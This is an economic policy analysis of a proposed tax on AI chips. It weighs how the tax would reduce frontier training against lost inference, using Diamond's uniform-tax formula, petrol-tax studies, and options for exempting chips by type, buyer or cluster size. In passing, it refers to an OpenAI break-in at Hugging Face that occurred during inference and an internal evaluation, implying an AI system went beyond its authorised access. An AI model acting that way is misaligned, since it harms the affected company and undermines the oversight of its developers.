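
The tax would probably not push many customers from open-weight models to closed ones. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 87 per cent less than closed models of similar measured intelligence. If a closed model costs $1 and a comparable open-weight one costs 13 cents, the tax adds about 1.8 cents to the price of the closed model and 1.1 cents to the price of the open-weight one. The price gap hardly changes, so most of the fall in use at cheap hosts would come from customers who use less AI or choose smaller models.

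### Would developers cut training?

The studies of OpenRouter cover only inference. Training has no comparable marketplace where researchers can observe how the amount of computing changes with price, and developers do not disclose which runs they would have done if chips were cheaper. Training's sensitivity to price could be well below or well above the 0.5 in the earlier example.

One argument that training responds little to chip prices is that a developer that skipped a generation of models could lose most of its sales within months. Models released in the six months to September 2026 brought in over 80 per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, according to the prospectus quoted in OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). None of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed in February of that year. Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does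 not automate its own research, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

Anthropic could also afford to continue. A 12.5 per cent rise would have added about $740 million to the cost of its training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, and about $1.1 billion to the cost of all its computing. Its free cash flow in that period was $3.4 billion, and it had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. The leading developers also kept expanding while GPU rents rose by 30 per cent. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because their own demand probably helped to raise the rents, and they might have expanded faster at the old price.

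Competition explains why developers train so much, but they may still train less when chips cost more. Suppose two developers compete for a market worth $40 billion, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined training compute. If one uses x units, the other uses y, and a unit costs c billion dollars, the first chooses x to maximise 40x/(x + y) − cx. The best choice satisfies 40y/(x + y)² = c. When both developers choose the same amount, each spends $10 billion, whatever a unit costs. Because spending stays fixed, the sensitivity of training to cost is exactly 1, and a 12.5 per cent rise in costs reduces training by about 11 per cent. The tax does not change either developer's chance of winning, because both cut back equally.

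The result would be different if customers would pay only for models above a certain level of capability. A developer would then have to reach that level at almost any chip price, so higher prices might barely reduce the amount of computation it uses for training.

The opposing argument is that research is easier to cut than serving because it brings in no immediate revenue. Anthropic earned almost $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent serving paying customers, so moving chips from research to serving would help its cash flow immediately, as long as enough customers were waiting. More than half of R&D compute appears to go to experiments, and a developer could drop the least promising ones without cancelling a large run. OpenAI's safety pauses in 2026 also showed that frontier training can wait for weeks, although a price increase would last longer than two weeks.

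Long contracts make it harder to save money by cutting research. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion and Google at least $114.5 billion over the coming years, regardless of how much computing it uses. Cutting research would therefore help Anthropic's finances only if it could use the freed chips to serve more customers or rent them to another company.

SpaceXAI has rented out some of its computing capacity. Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month for computing at the Colossus and Colossus II data centres, according to a filing by SpaceXAI's parent company, SpaceX (quoted in Willison, 2026). SpaceXAI was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus II at the same time. A developer that can rent out its chips gives up that income when it keeps them for training. But the deal does not show that SpaceXAI trained less, because it also planned a major expansion of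 Colossus II. Anthropic could also use the rented chips for its own training.

If sellers add only the extra cost to their prices, the serving estimates suggest that a sensitivity above 0.17 would make training fall by a larger percentage than Anthropic's paid serving. The sensitivity would have to exceed about 0.8 for training to fall by more than use of the illustrative open-weight host. Training is therefore more likely than paid serving to shrink by the larger percentage at a leading developer with high margins. However, some of the biggest percentage falls could come at companies that sell cheap access to open-weight models and do no frontier training. These conclusions are tentative because nobody can say with confidence whether training's sensitivity is nearer to zero or one.

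### When the response would come

A company that has paid the tax on a chip cannot recover the money by leaving the chip idle. The next hour of use costs only electricity and upkeep, so the tax gives the company no reason to turn away customers or stop a training run already under way. The company responds when it orders its next chips. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a tax might have little effect on its computing for a year or more. For chips it has ordered but not received, much would depend on whether its contracts allow Amazon or Google to add a new tax to the price.

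The effect on the total would build up quickly, because the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. If that growth continued and the tax led buyers to order 11 per cent less new computing, the stock would be about 7 per cent smaller after one year, and 10 per cent smaller after two, than it would have been without the tax. As computing became scarcer, rents would rise even on old chips on which nobody had paid the tax, and the owners of those chips would make an extra profit.

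A buyer also has to consider all of a chip's uses over its life. Developers often train on their newest chips and later use the same chips to serve customers, because a large training run needs thousands of fast chips working together, while a finished model can run on far fewer. There are exceptions, since the largest models also benefit from new chips when serving customers.

Suppose a $30,000 chip will be worth $20,000 to a developer over two years of training and $14,000 over the following three years of serving customers. The total of $34,000 makes the chip worth buying, although neither use would justify it alone. A 25 per cent tax raises the price to $37,500, so the developer does not buy it. The developer then loses two years of computing for training, followed by three years of computing for serving customers. Someone who measured the effect in the first year would see only the fall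 in training.

The tax also divides unevenly between the chip's two uses, because a chip is most valuable when it is new. Training takes the first two of the chip's five years, or 40 per cent of its life. Epoch AI estimates that the cost-effectiveness of AI chips has improved by about 30 per cent a year. If an old chip's rental value falls to match, those two years account for 56 per cent of the chip's lifetime value. In a shortage like that of 2026, when rents rise, old chips keep more of their value and serving accounts for more of the total.

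A tax on new chips would also encourage owners to keep old ones running longer. If those old chips mainly serve customers, more of the early reduction would fall on training. This effect would fade quickly if total computing capacity kept tripling each year, because chips bought before the tax would make up only about a ninth of that capacity after two years.

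## What does it cost to tax inference along with training?

If most of the danger lies in frontier training, a chip tax helps when it reduces training and does harm when it reduces useful inference, so the right rate depends on how the two effects compare. Economists worked out the general answer in the 1970s while studying congested facilities such as roads, where drivers have to pay the same toll even though they cause very different amounts of congestion.

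### The best single rate

Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, asked how high a surcharge should be if everybody has to pay the same one. His answer is an average of the harm that different users do to others, with more weight on the users who respond more to price. For two uses of chips, the formula is:

t* = (xh + yk) / (x + y)

Here t* is the best tax on a chip-hour, which is one hour of one chip's time. One more chip-hour does harm h to other people if it is used for training and harm k if it is used for inference. When the price of a chip-hour rises by $1, training falls by x chip-hours and inference by y.

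Struyven's *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing* (2012) derives Diamond's formula by adding up everyone's welfare and working out how it changes when the tax rises slightly. Suppose a chip-hour costs p to supply, the tax is t, and the government adds one cent. Training falls by x/100 chip-hours and inference by y/100. Companies buy until the last chip-hour is worth exactly what they pay, so each one they give up was worth p + t to them. It would have cost only p to supply, so society loses t but avoids the harm, for a net gain of h − t per chip-hour of training and k − t per chip-hour of inference. The tax on chip-hours that companies still buy only moves money from them to the government, so it doesn't change total welfare. The government should therefore keep raising the tax until x(h − t) + y(k − t) reaches zero, and solving for t gives the formula.

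When the tax is near zero, buyers lose almost nothing on the chip-hours they give up. A small uniform tax is therefore better than none if training is harmful and inference is merely harmless, but it is hard to know how small the tax should be.

### An example with 100 chip-hours

Suppose a chip-hour costs $2, and companies use 30 chip-hours for training and 70 for inference. That 30 per cent is towards the top of the earlier estimates of frontier R&D's share of the tax base. Each chip-hour of training does $1 of harm to others, and inference does none. A 1 per cent (2-cent) rise in price reduces each use by 1 per cent. If demand is linear, a $1 rise therefore reduces training by 15 chip-hours and inference by 35. The best uniform tax is the average harm from those 50 chip-hours, which is 15 × $1 ÷ 50, or $0.30 per chip-hour.

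| Tax per chip-hour | Harm avoided | Value lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.30 on everything | $4.50 | $2.25 | $2.25 |
| $0.60 on everything | $9.00 | $9.00 | None |
| $1 on everything | $15.00 | $25.00 | −$10.00 |
| $1 on training only | $15.00 | $7.50 | $7.50 |

The best uniform tax gains 30 per cent of what a training-only tax would. Training also accounts for 30 per cent of the total response to price (15 chip-hours out of 50), and the two percentages are always equal when demand is a straight line and only one use is harmful. Taxing every chip-hour at $1, the full harm done by a chip-hour of training, would leave society $10 worse off than having no tax.

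A $0.30 tax on a $2 chip-hour is a rate of 15 per cent. If chips make up half the cost of computing, the government would need to tax the price of chips at about 30 per cent to add that much to the cost of a chip-hour. This is not a recommended rate, because the $1 of harm is an invented figure, and the best rate would double if the harm were $2.

Changing the price sensitivities changes the best rate a great deal.

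| Price sensitivity | Best uniform tax | Share of the gain from a training-only tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for both | $0.30 | 30% |
| 0.5 for training, 1.5 for inference | $0.13 | 13% |
| 1.5 for training, 0.5 for inference | $0.56 | 56% |

The two sensitivities affect the best tax rate only through their ratio. If both fell to 0.5, the best tax would still be $0.30, but the net gain would halve because companies would respond less to the tax. Nobody knows this ratio, because researchers have measured price sensitivity for inference but not for training. A government might ignore the ratio and charge the average harm per chip-hour, which is $0.30 in every case. If inference were three times as sensitive as training, that tax would be slightly worse than no tax.

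The example also treats all inference as harmless, although OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face happened during inference. With both sensitivities at 1, the best uniform tax would do as well as a $1 tax on training alone only if about 25 of the 70 chip-hours of inference were as harmful as training. Research agents and internal tests might account for some of those 25, but answers to ordinary customers probably would not. The comparison makes the training-only tax look somewhat better than it is, because it ignores that developers can replace training with inference.

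Diamond's formula also assumes that one company's demand for chips does not depend on how many chips others use. Without that assumption, he found, the best surcharge can be zero or negative even when every user harms the others. Struyven gives an example with two drivers. The first drives less when the toll rises, while the second cares mainly about congestion. A toll takes the first driver off the road, the second starts driving because there is less traffic, and the best toll in this example is zero.

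Something similar could happen with chips during a shortage. Suppose a tax leads companies that host cheap open-weight models to cancel their chip orders, while Anthropic, which has been short of computing power, is willing to pay the tax on every chip it can get. The chips from the cancelled orders could go to Anthropic or its rivals, and frontier training might grow.

### Evidence from cars and petrol

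Governments have long taxed petrol at one rate, although some cars pollute far more per gallon than others. Knittel and Sandler (2013), in *The Welfare Impact of Indirect Pigouvian Taxation*, used about 120 million California smog checks to measure how much each car polluted and how its mileage changed with the price of petrol. They estimate that the best uniform petrol tax would have removed only 30 per cent of the welfare loss from three local pollutants from 1998 to 2008, and only a quarter in the second half of that period. The published version, *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation* (Knittel and Sandler, 2018), puts the share removed at less than a third.

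The tax performed this badly even though drivers of the dirtiest cars cut back the most. Over about two years, a 10 per cent rise in the price of petrol reduced mileage by 2.9 per cent among the quarter of cars that emitted the most nitrogen oxides, and hardly changed it among the cleanest quarter. As a result, the best tax was about 50 per cent higher than one based on average harm, and each gallon saved brought about 90 per cent more health benefit than an estimate based on average harm. A chip tax would have the same advantage if frontier training were more sensitive to price than inference.

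The spread in harm between cars limited what the petrol tax could achieve. Knittel and Sandler show that if the logarithm of harm per mile follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best uniform tax leaves a fraction 1 − e^(−σ²) of the loss in place. Leaving 70 per cent corresponds to a σ of about 1.1, at which a car one standard deviation dirtier than the typical car does three times the harm per mile. If one standard deviation meant ten times the harm per chip-hour, the best uniform tax would remove about half of 1 per cent of the loss. The harm from AI need not follow this kind of bell curve, but it surely differs more between a frontier training run and a request for a recipe than harm per mile does between most cars.

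Knittel and Sandler also tested ways to improve on a uniform petrol tax. Letting each county set its own tax removed less than 5 additional percentage points of the loss, and scrapping the dirtiest tenth of cars removed an additional 14. The largest improvement came from varying the tax by type of car, particularly by age. Fullerton and West (2010), in *Tax and Subsidy Combinations for the Control of Car Pollution*, had looked for the best combination of taxes on petrol, engine size and vehicle age, using data on 1,261 drivers and their cars. Knittel and Sandler, who had data on far more cars, including direct measurements of their emissions, found that a uniform petrol tax removed much less of the loss than Fullerton and West had calculated.

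Some imperfect taxes work much better than others. *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2018) measures how well the thing a government taxes predicts the harm it wants to prevent. US fuel-economy rules treat two models with the same rating alike, even if one typically lasts for many more miles and so emits more carbon over its life. The rules therefore achieved only a quarter to a third of the gain from a policy that also accounted for lifetime mileage. But when the only flaw was an inaccurate laboratory test of fuel economy, the policy achieved more than 95 per cent of the ideal gain. A chip tax is closer to the first case, because the number of chips a company buys does not show what it will do with them.

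A fuel tax can be worth having even if it measures harm badly. *Does Britain or The United States Have the Right Gas Tax?* puts the best petrol tax at $1.01 a gallon in the United States and $1.34 in Britain, with congestion the largest component in both. Yet a driver pays the same tax on a gallon burned on an empty road, where it causes no congestion. *Does Britain or the United States Have the Right Gasoline Tax?*, another version of the study, gives $0.95 and $1.29. Estimates of the best chip tax would vary far more than the estimates in these two versions.

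Drivers also reduced their tax bills without driving less. *Efficient taxation of fuel and road use* notes that households avoid part of a fuel tax by buying more efficient cars, which lowers the benefit from each litre saved because those cars take up just as much road. An AI developer could likewise save tax by getting more computing out of each taxed chip, without making the training run any smaller or less dangerous.

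### What users would lose

A person who pays for an AI service presumably thinks it is worth at least its price, and any value above the price is consumer surplus. If someone would pay $30 for a subscription that costs $20, the surplus is $10.

Estimates of total surplus depend heavily on guesses about how much people would buy at prices they have never faced. Suppose Anthropic's customers have the price sensitivity of 1.11 that Demirer and colleagues measured. On revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, their surplus was about $7 billion if demand follows a straight line, but about $148 billion if the sensitivity stays at 1.11 as the price rises.

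A moderate tax would destroy only a small part of either amount, because customers first give up the use they value least. If computing costs rise by 12.5 per cent, a host that sells at cost loses 12 per cent of its use. That lost use was worth at most 12.5 per cent more than it cost to supply, and the net loss is about 0.8 cents per dollar of revenue.

If Anthropic passed on only the extra cost, it would lose about 2 per cent of its use. For each dollar's worth of use that customers give up, society saves about 15 cents of computing and loses about 85 cents of value, most of which was Anthropic's margin. That loss comes to about 1.7 cents per dollar of revenue, or $280 million in the first half of 2026, nearly as much as the tax would have cost Anthropic on the same computing. This is probably an overestimate, because some customers would switch to a rival and Anthropic could use the freed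 chips to serve customers who were waiting. Even so, Diamond's formula understates the damage when sellers already charge much more than their costs, because it assumes that buyers pay only the cost of supply plus the tax.

Free users might lose more, since a developer can respond to higher costs by tightening free usage limits. In the example with 100 chip-hours, the $0.30 tax removes the 10.5 least valuable chip-hours of inference, at a net loss of $1.58. If a developer instead cut 10.5 chip-hours at random, the loss would be $10.50, because the average chip-hour of inference is worth $3 and costs $2. The real loss from a limit would be somewhere between the two, because a student with fewer questions left will probably use them to study for an exam rather than to get film recommendations.

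Businesses' gains are harder to judge. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) calls AI's economic effects disappointing so far, except in narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. It attributes this partly to slow adoption and to the reorganisation of work, which often lowers productivity before raising it. If this is right, today's spending understates what AI will later be worth to companies, and a tax that delayed adoption would also delay those gains.

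But the price of computing may not be what keeps most companies from adopting AI. An insurer, for example, might have to spend $1 million retraining staff before it could benefit from an AI service that costs $200,000 a year. A 9 per cent price increase would add $18,000 a year, which is unlikely to change whether the insurer buys the service.

### Researchers and poorer countries

A chip tax would raise the price of a chatbot subscription much less than the price of raw computing. If Anthropic passed on only its extra costs, a $20 monthly subscription would rise by about 37 cents. A university that rents chips for its own experiments would face the full 12.5 per cent increase. Bornstein and Bedi argue that the cost of computing already keeps academics and smaller companies from working on the most advanced models. They note that nearly 70 per cent of people who completed AI doctorates in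 2023 took jobs in industry, though they attribute this to high pay as well as better access to computing.

Expensive chips can also lead developers to find cheaper methods. Bornstein and Bedi suggest that US export controls pushed the Chinese developer DeepSeek to find ways of training and running models with less computing. A tax might have a similar but milder effect, which would eventually reduce costs for users. It would also make frontier training cheaper, which would partly defeat the tax's purpose.

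For poorer countries, it matters where a government collects the tax. Irwin and colleagues would collect their token tax where people use the tokens, so countries with few data centres would receive revenue from their own citizens' use. Under a US chip tax, a nurse in Kenya who used a model running in Indiana might bear part of the tax through a higher price or a tighter usage limit, but all the revenue would go to the US Treasury.

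### Benefits and harms to other people

Buyers weigh the benefits they receive, which Diamond's formula already accounts for. They have no reason to weigh benefits to others, which economists call positive spillovers. If a hospital uses AI to find a better way to schedule operations and publishes the method, other hospitals benefit without paying for the computing.

Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, suggests that spillovers might even justify subsidising computing. Chip makers learn to produce chips more cheaply as they make more, which helps future buyers, although he accepts that Nvidia may keep most of this benefit. AI may also, like steam power or electricity, let other companies invent products whose value the AI developer cannot capture. Albrecht does not press the point because he distrusts arguments from externalities in general, which people can use to assert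 either that AI is wonderful or that it is going to kill everyone.

In Diamond's formula, a benefit to others is a negative value of k. The table shows how the best rate changes if each chip-hour of inference benefits others by $0.25, and how large the benefit must be for the best rate to be zero.

| Price sensitivity | Best rate with a $0.25 benefit | Benefit that makes the best rate zero |
|---|---|---|
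| 1 for both | $0.13 tax | $0.43 |
| 0.5 for training, 1.5 for inference | $0.09 subsidy | $0.14 |
| 1.5 for training, 0.5 for inference | $0.45 tax | $1.29 |

If inference responds to chip prices much more than training does, a fairly small benefit to others from inference is enough to make the best policy a chip subsidy instead of a tax, even though the subsidy would also make dangerous training cheaper.

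Inference can also harm other people. Faivre and Cen report that the utility AEP Ohio told households to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. They also describe Falk and Tsoukalas's argument that companies that replace workers with AI ignore the spending other businesses lose when those workers have less money. If every chip-hour, whatever its use, did an extra 10 cents of harm, the best uniform tax would rise by 10 cents. A chip tax suits that kind of harm better than frontier risk, although an electricity tax would be better still for strain on the grid.

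Inference both benefits and harms third parties, so zero is a reasonable guess for its net spillover. But that guess could easily be off by 14 cents on a $2 chip-hour, which is enough to remove the case for a tax if inference is more sensitive to price than training is.

### Taxing goods that companies use in production

Many economists object to a chip tax for a different reason, which comes from a 1971 article. In it, Diamond and James Mirrlees argued that a government should raise revenue by taxing what people consume rather than the goods companies use to make other goods.

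Suppose an insurer can process a batch of claims with $100 of AI computing or $110 of clerical work. A tax that adds 12.5 per cent to the cost of computing raises the $100 to $112.50, so the insurer chooses clerical work. Processing the same claims then uses $10 more of society's resources, and the government collects nothing. A tax on insurance policies would have raised money without changing how the insurer processed its claims. Economists call the principle that taxes should not distort how firms produce "production efficiency". Its main condition, according to Struyven (2012) in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I*, is that the government sets its other taxes at their best levels.

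Korinek and Lockwood apply the principle to AI and treat a compute tax as a tax on capital, like a tax on machine tools. They would rather tax the AI services that households buy, and exempt businesses, while people still do most of the consuming. They recommend exempting AI development if governments eventually need a compute tax. This approach would tax a household's request for a recipe but not a developer's frontier training run, which is nearly the reverse of a tax aimed at frontier risk. Irwin and colleagues also want to tax final services, to avoid discouraging developers from investing.

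Albrecht adds that taxes on inputs compound along the supply chain, so a 10 per cent tariff on imported car parts can become a 30 per cent tax on the finished car. Such compounding seems less likely for a chip tax, because the government would collect it only once on each chip. Final prices would rise by more than the tax only if companies along the supply chain added a percentage margin to their higher costs.

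The usual reply is that production efficiency applies to taxes that raise revenue, not to corrective taxes. If the insurer's AI method also did $15 of harm to other people, its true cost would be $115, and it would be right for the tax to steer the insurer towards clerical work. Korinek and Lockwood themselves list taxes on harmful side effects among the lessons of standard tax theory, because such taxes can make an economy more efficient. *Efficient taxation of fuel and road use* cites a similar result by Jacobs and de Mooij (2015), who found that a tax on polluting goods belongs in a tax system designed to maximise welfare.

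This reply justifies a tax on harmful training but not on harmless inference. In the example with 100 chip-hours, the $1.58 lost on inference is the kind of waste that Diamond and Mirrlees warned about. But Diamond's formula already subtracts this loss, so a critic who accepts the best uniform rate and then also objects on grounds of production efficiency counts the same loss twice.

Some economists also see reasons unrelated to frontier risk to tax productive uses of AI. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) use a mathematical model to find that a government should start taxing AI when office workers begin to consider moving to manual jobs. Korinek and Lockwood describe work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz concluding that a government may do well to discourage technologies that replace workers if compensating those workers later is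 costly.

Korinek and Lockwood also make an exception for chip makers that earn monopoly profits, because taxing profits beyond what a company needs to keep producing does not discourage production. If Nvidia absorbed all of a chip tax during a shortage, users would lose nothing and the government would raise revenue with little economic harm. But training would not shrink either, so the tax would not improve safety unless the government spent the revenue on it.

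### What the revenue could offset

Most of what chip buyers lose goes to the government. In the example, a $0.30 tax costs buyers $27.75 and raises $25.50, so only $2.25 is lost overall. The government could return the $25.50, but paying companies according to how many chip-hours they used would cancel the tax's effect on both training and inference.

In their survey of redistributive policies, Growiec and colleagues conclude that a tax on capital such as computing hardware reduces inequality if the revenue funds an equal basic income for everyone, reduces it less if the revenue subsidises wages, and increases it if the revenue subsidises AI. They also expect a token tax to become ineffective in the long run, because its base would vanish while the base of a hardware tax would grow. In their model, once AI can do all essential work, nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital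 such as chips and robots, and hardly any to the owners of AI software.

A tax on AI chips would raise modest sums for now. A worldwide tax of 25 per cent on Nvidia's data-centre sales, which are about $430 billion a year, would raise roughly $108 billion a year if sales did not fall. That is about $13 per person worldwide, or $316 per person in the United States if Americans received all of it. Albrecht quotes Korinek as expecting a compute tax to raise only a little money.

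The government could instead use the revenue to cut taxes that do more damage. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) put the loss from raising one more dollar of tax at about 40 cents. If the $25.50 replaced other taxes, it would avoid about $10 of this loss, over four times the net gain from correcting the harm.

But the notes also describe an opposing effect, in which higher prices can lead people to work slightly less. This reduces revenue from wage taxes and forces the government to raise them again. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, Ian Parry calculated in 1995 that, after both effects, the best pollution tax was 63 per cent of the harm. The same adjustment would lower the best tax in the example from $0.30 to $0.19. This adjustment might be wrong for AI, because if AI replaces workers, a tax on it could increase employment and raise more revenue from wage taxes.

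Faivre and Cen suggest spending the revenue on inspectors and technical experts to oversee AI companies, a use more closely related to frontier risk. After the $0.30 tax, training in the example still does $25.50 of harm, so there is plenty left for oversight to prevent. Such spending is worthwhile if each dollar prevents more than a dollar of harm, but in that case a government should pay for it whether or not it taxes chips. The result counts as a benefit of the chip tax only if legislators would not have funded the oversight another way.

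## Can the tax spare inference by kind of chip or kind of buyer?

In the example with 100 chip-hours, a tax on training alone did more than three times as much good as the best uniform tax. A customs officer can see what kind of chip is being imported and who is importing it, but not what it will be used for. If either the kind of chip or the buyer predicted that use well, the government could exempt inference at the point of sale, without inspecting data centres.

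### Arithmetic, memory and links

To write one token, a chip reads all of a model's parameters from memory and does only about two operations with each. It spends most of its time waiting for memory, so its speed depends mainly on bandwidth, the amount of data it can read per second. In training, the chip reads the parameters once and applies them to thousands of tokens together, so the speed of its arithmetic matters more. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, uses this distinction as a rule of thumb to compare chips in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). Training also needs fast links between chips, because thousands of them have to combine their corrections to the parameters before any can start the next step.

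Nvidia's H20 shows how far a designer can separate arithmetic speed from memory bandwidth. Nvidia made it for China, with arithmetic slow enough to stay under US export limits. The H200, from the same Hopper generation, is almost six times as powerful by IFP's measure. But Nvidia lists the H20's memory bandwidth as 4,000 gigabytes per second, more than the 3,350 for the H100, which has the same processor as the H200 but less memory.

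Suppose an H20 and an H100 each run a model with 10 billion parameters, stored at one byte each. The H20 can read the whole model 400 times a second and the H100 335 times, which limits how fast each can generate text for one user. When many people use the model at once, each reading produces a token for every user, until there are too many users for the chip to do the arithmetic in time.

| People using the chip at once | H20, most tokens per second | H100, most tokens per second |
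|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 335 |
| 40 | 16,000 | 13,400 |
| 300 | 16,500 | 100,000 |

The H20 is better for serving a few users at once but far worse for serving many. The table leaves out the memory that each user's conversation takes up, and long conversations make bandwidth more important. Even so, a company that serves millions of people cheaply also wants chips that do arithmetic quickly. It needs that speed to read long prompts too, since a chip can process all the words in a prompt together, much as it does in training.

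### Exempting chips that are poor at training

If the government taxed the H100 at 25 per cent and exempted the H20, few developers would train on H20s to save tax, because they would need about six to match one H100. If an H20 cost $15,000, six would cost $90,000, while a $30,000 H100 would cost $37,500 with the tax. The tax would have to exceed 200 per cent before switching to H20s saved money.

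The exemption would be less successful at confining the tax to training. Companies that serve many users would still buy H100s and pay the tax. Frontier developers could also use exempt chips for the inference in their research, which is a large part of that research. When Reflection trained its Beam model by reinforcement learning, 80 to 84 per cent of the chips were used to generate attempts at tasks, which is inference. Developers could also run research agents and internal evaluations on exempt chips, including the kind of evaluation that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

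Chip makers sell some chips for one kind of work, but their labels are a poor guide for a tax office. Amazon named its Trainium chips for training and its Inferentia chips for inference, yet it also uses Trainium to serve Claude to customers. In 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, an inference chip for reading very long prompts. It can do a lot of arithmetic but has relatively slow memory, so a rule that classed chips by their ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth would misclassify it as a training chip.

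Chip designers would also adapt to whatever the rule measured, as they did with export controls. The first US limits on AI chips, in 2022, depended partly on the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia then sold the H800, an H100 with slower links, in China, and DeepSeek used about 2,000 of them to train V3. In October 2023 the government replaced link speed with performance density, which is roughly arithmetic per unit of chip area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The new rule also created a "gray zone" for chips that met the limits but defeated their purpose. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the new limits.

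A tax could avoid a sharp cutoff by charging in proportion to a chip's arithmetic speed. If the H100 owed $7,500, the H20 would owe about $1,250. A designer who cut a chip's speed by 1 per cent would then save 1 per cent of the tax, whereas under a threshold exemption the same cut might save all of it.

### A higher rate on the newest chips

Another option is to tax only the latest generation of chips, on the theory that frontier developers buy it first. In December 2025, IFP compared Nvidia's Blackwell chips, then its newest, with the older H200. For the same money, Blackwell delivered about 1.5 times the training performance. Its advantage for inference ranged from almost nothing to fivefold, depending on the workload.

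These estimates imply a limit on how much a tax on Blackwell alone could raise the cost of each kind of work, because buyers can go back to the H200. The table assumes that H200s remain available at the same price.

| Work | Extra cost of using H200s | Rise in cost, 25% tax on Blackwell | Rise in cost, 100% tax on Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference that suits both chips | About 0% | About 0% | About 0% |
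| Training | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Inference that suits Blackwell best | 400% | 25% | 100% |

A 25 per cent tax on the newest chips would spare much ordinary inference, but it would raise the cost of the inference best suited to Blackwell as much as the cost of training. At 100 per cent, developers would train on H200s and their training costs would rise by half, while the cost of that inference would double. A high rate could therefore raise costs more for some customer inference than for training.

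In practice, a rush to buy H200s would raise their price, because they compete with Blackwell chips for the same memory and packaging capacity. Hopper could also fall further behind Blackwell in training. Blackwell can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is faster but less precise, and Hopper can't. IFP had no evidence that anyone was yet training large models this way at scale, but if developers learned to, a Hopper cluster would give only about a fifth as much training for the money as a Blackwell one. Training would then depend on the newest chips as heavily as the most demanding inference does. Nvidia has also begun to sell its next generation, Vera Rubin, so a legislature would have to keep revising its list of taxed chips.

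Older chips are used for frontier training as well as for serving customers. IFP found that a chip generation stays in use for frontier training for about four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters still used mainly Hopper chips.

### Buyers who are not users

The tax is hard to target by buyer because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. A tax on chip purchases by frontier developers would raise little from either company. Exempting cloud companies because most of their customers do ordinary work would also exempt frontier training in rented data centres.

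Export controls have shown how easily companies can get around a rule about buying chips by renting them. Companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers, and data centres there supplied computing to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Those companies had a stronger motive than a tax would create, since renting was their only lawful way to use the chips. But a developer that already rents most of its computing would have to change little to benefit from a cloud exemption.

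A data centre's use can also change after the chips are sold. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, built Colossus to train its Grok models. In June 2025 the Colossus fleet had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 of the newer GB200s, according to IFP. The company later rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a rival that can use the chips for training, research or serving customers.

Suppose a 25 per cent tax on training chips had applied when xAI bought those 200,000 Hopper chips at $30,000 each. The tax would have been $1.5 billion. If xAI had paid it and Anthropic then used the chips to answer customers' questions, the government would have taxed the deployment it meant to spare. If xAI had truthfully claimed an exemption for serving Grok's users and Anthropic then used the chips for training, the government would have lost that revenue.

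### Small purchases and small clusters

An exemption by size looks more promising, because a frontier training run needs thousands of chips and a hospital may need 50. The export rule that the Biden administration published in January 2025 offers a precedent. Its Low Processing Performance exception, one of several that Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) lists, let each recipient import the equivalent of roughly 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. The government never enforced the rule, so nobody knows how well the exception would have worked.

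The obvious way to abuse such an exemption is to split an order among several companies. Suppose each buyer's first 500 chips a year are exempt from a tax of $7,500 per chip. Reflection used 6,144 GPUs to pretrain Beam. A developer that wanted that many new chips could set up 13 companies, buy no more than 500 through each, and save $46 million. Registering 13 companies would cost very little by comparison. An allowance of five chips would make splitting much less attractive, because the same developer would need 1,229 companies and save at most $37,500 through each. But five chips would be too few for the hospital.

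The government could count all companies under common ownership as one buyer. That would stop the 13 subsidiaries, but not 13 independent cloud companies that each bought 500 chips and rented them to the same developer. If the government counted the chips at each site instead, developers would find it harder to evade the tax on a large pretraining run, which needs fast links between its chips. A site count would catch fewer experiments, because a developer can run hundreds of small ones in different buildings. Experiments seem to take more than half of R&D compute, so a size exemption could leave a lot of frontier research untaxed even if nobody hid a large run.

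A size exemption also spares little inference. OpenAI serves the public with hundreds of thousands of chips, and none would qualify under any limit meant for hospitals and universities. The exemption would protect researchers who pay for raw computing, who would otherwise face the largest price increase, but it would not help a student using a popular chatbot.

### The tariff of January 2026

The United States has tried exemptions by use. On 14 January 2026 President Trump ordered a 25 per cent tariff, starting the next day, on certain advanced chips and machines that contain them. The tariff applies to chips within two narrow bands, the first of which covers a total processing performance (TPP) between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. TPP is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits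 in each number. The H200 falls within this band because it does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, giving it a TPP of about 16,000, and has a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The H100 has the same TPP but less memory bandwidth, so it falls outside the band.

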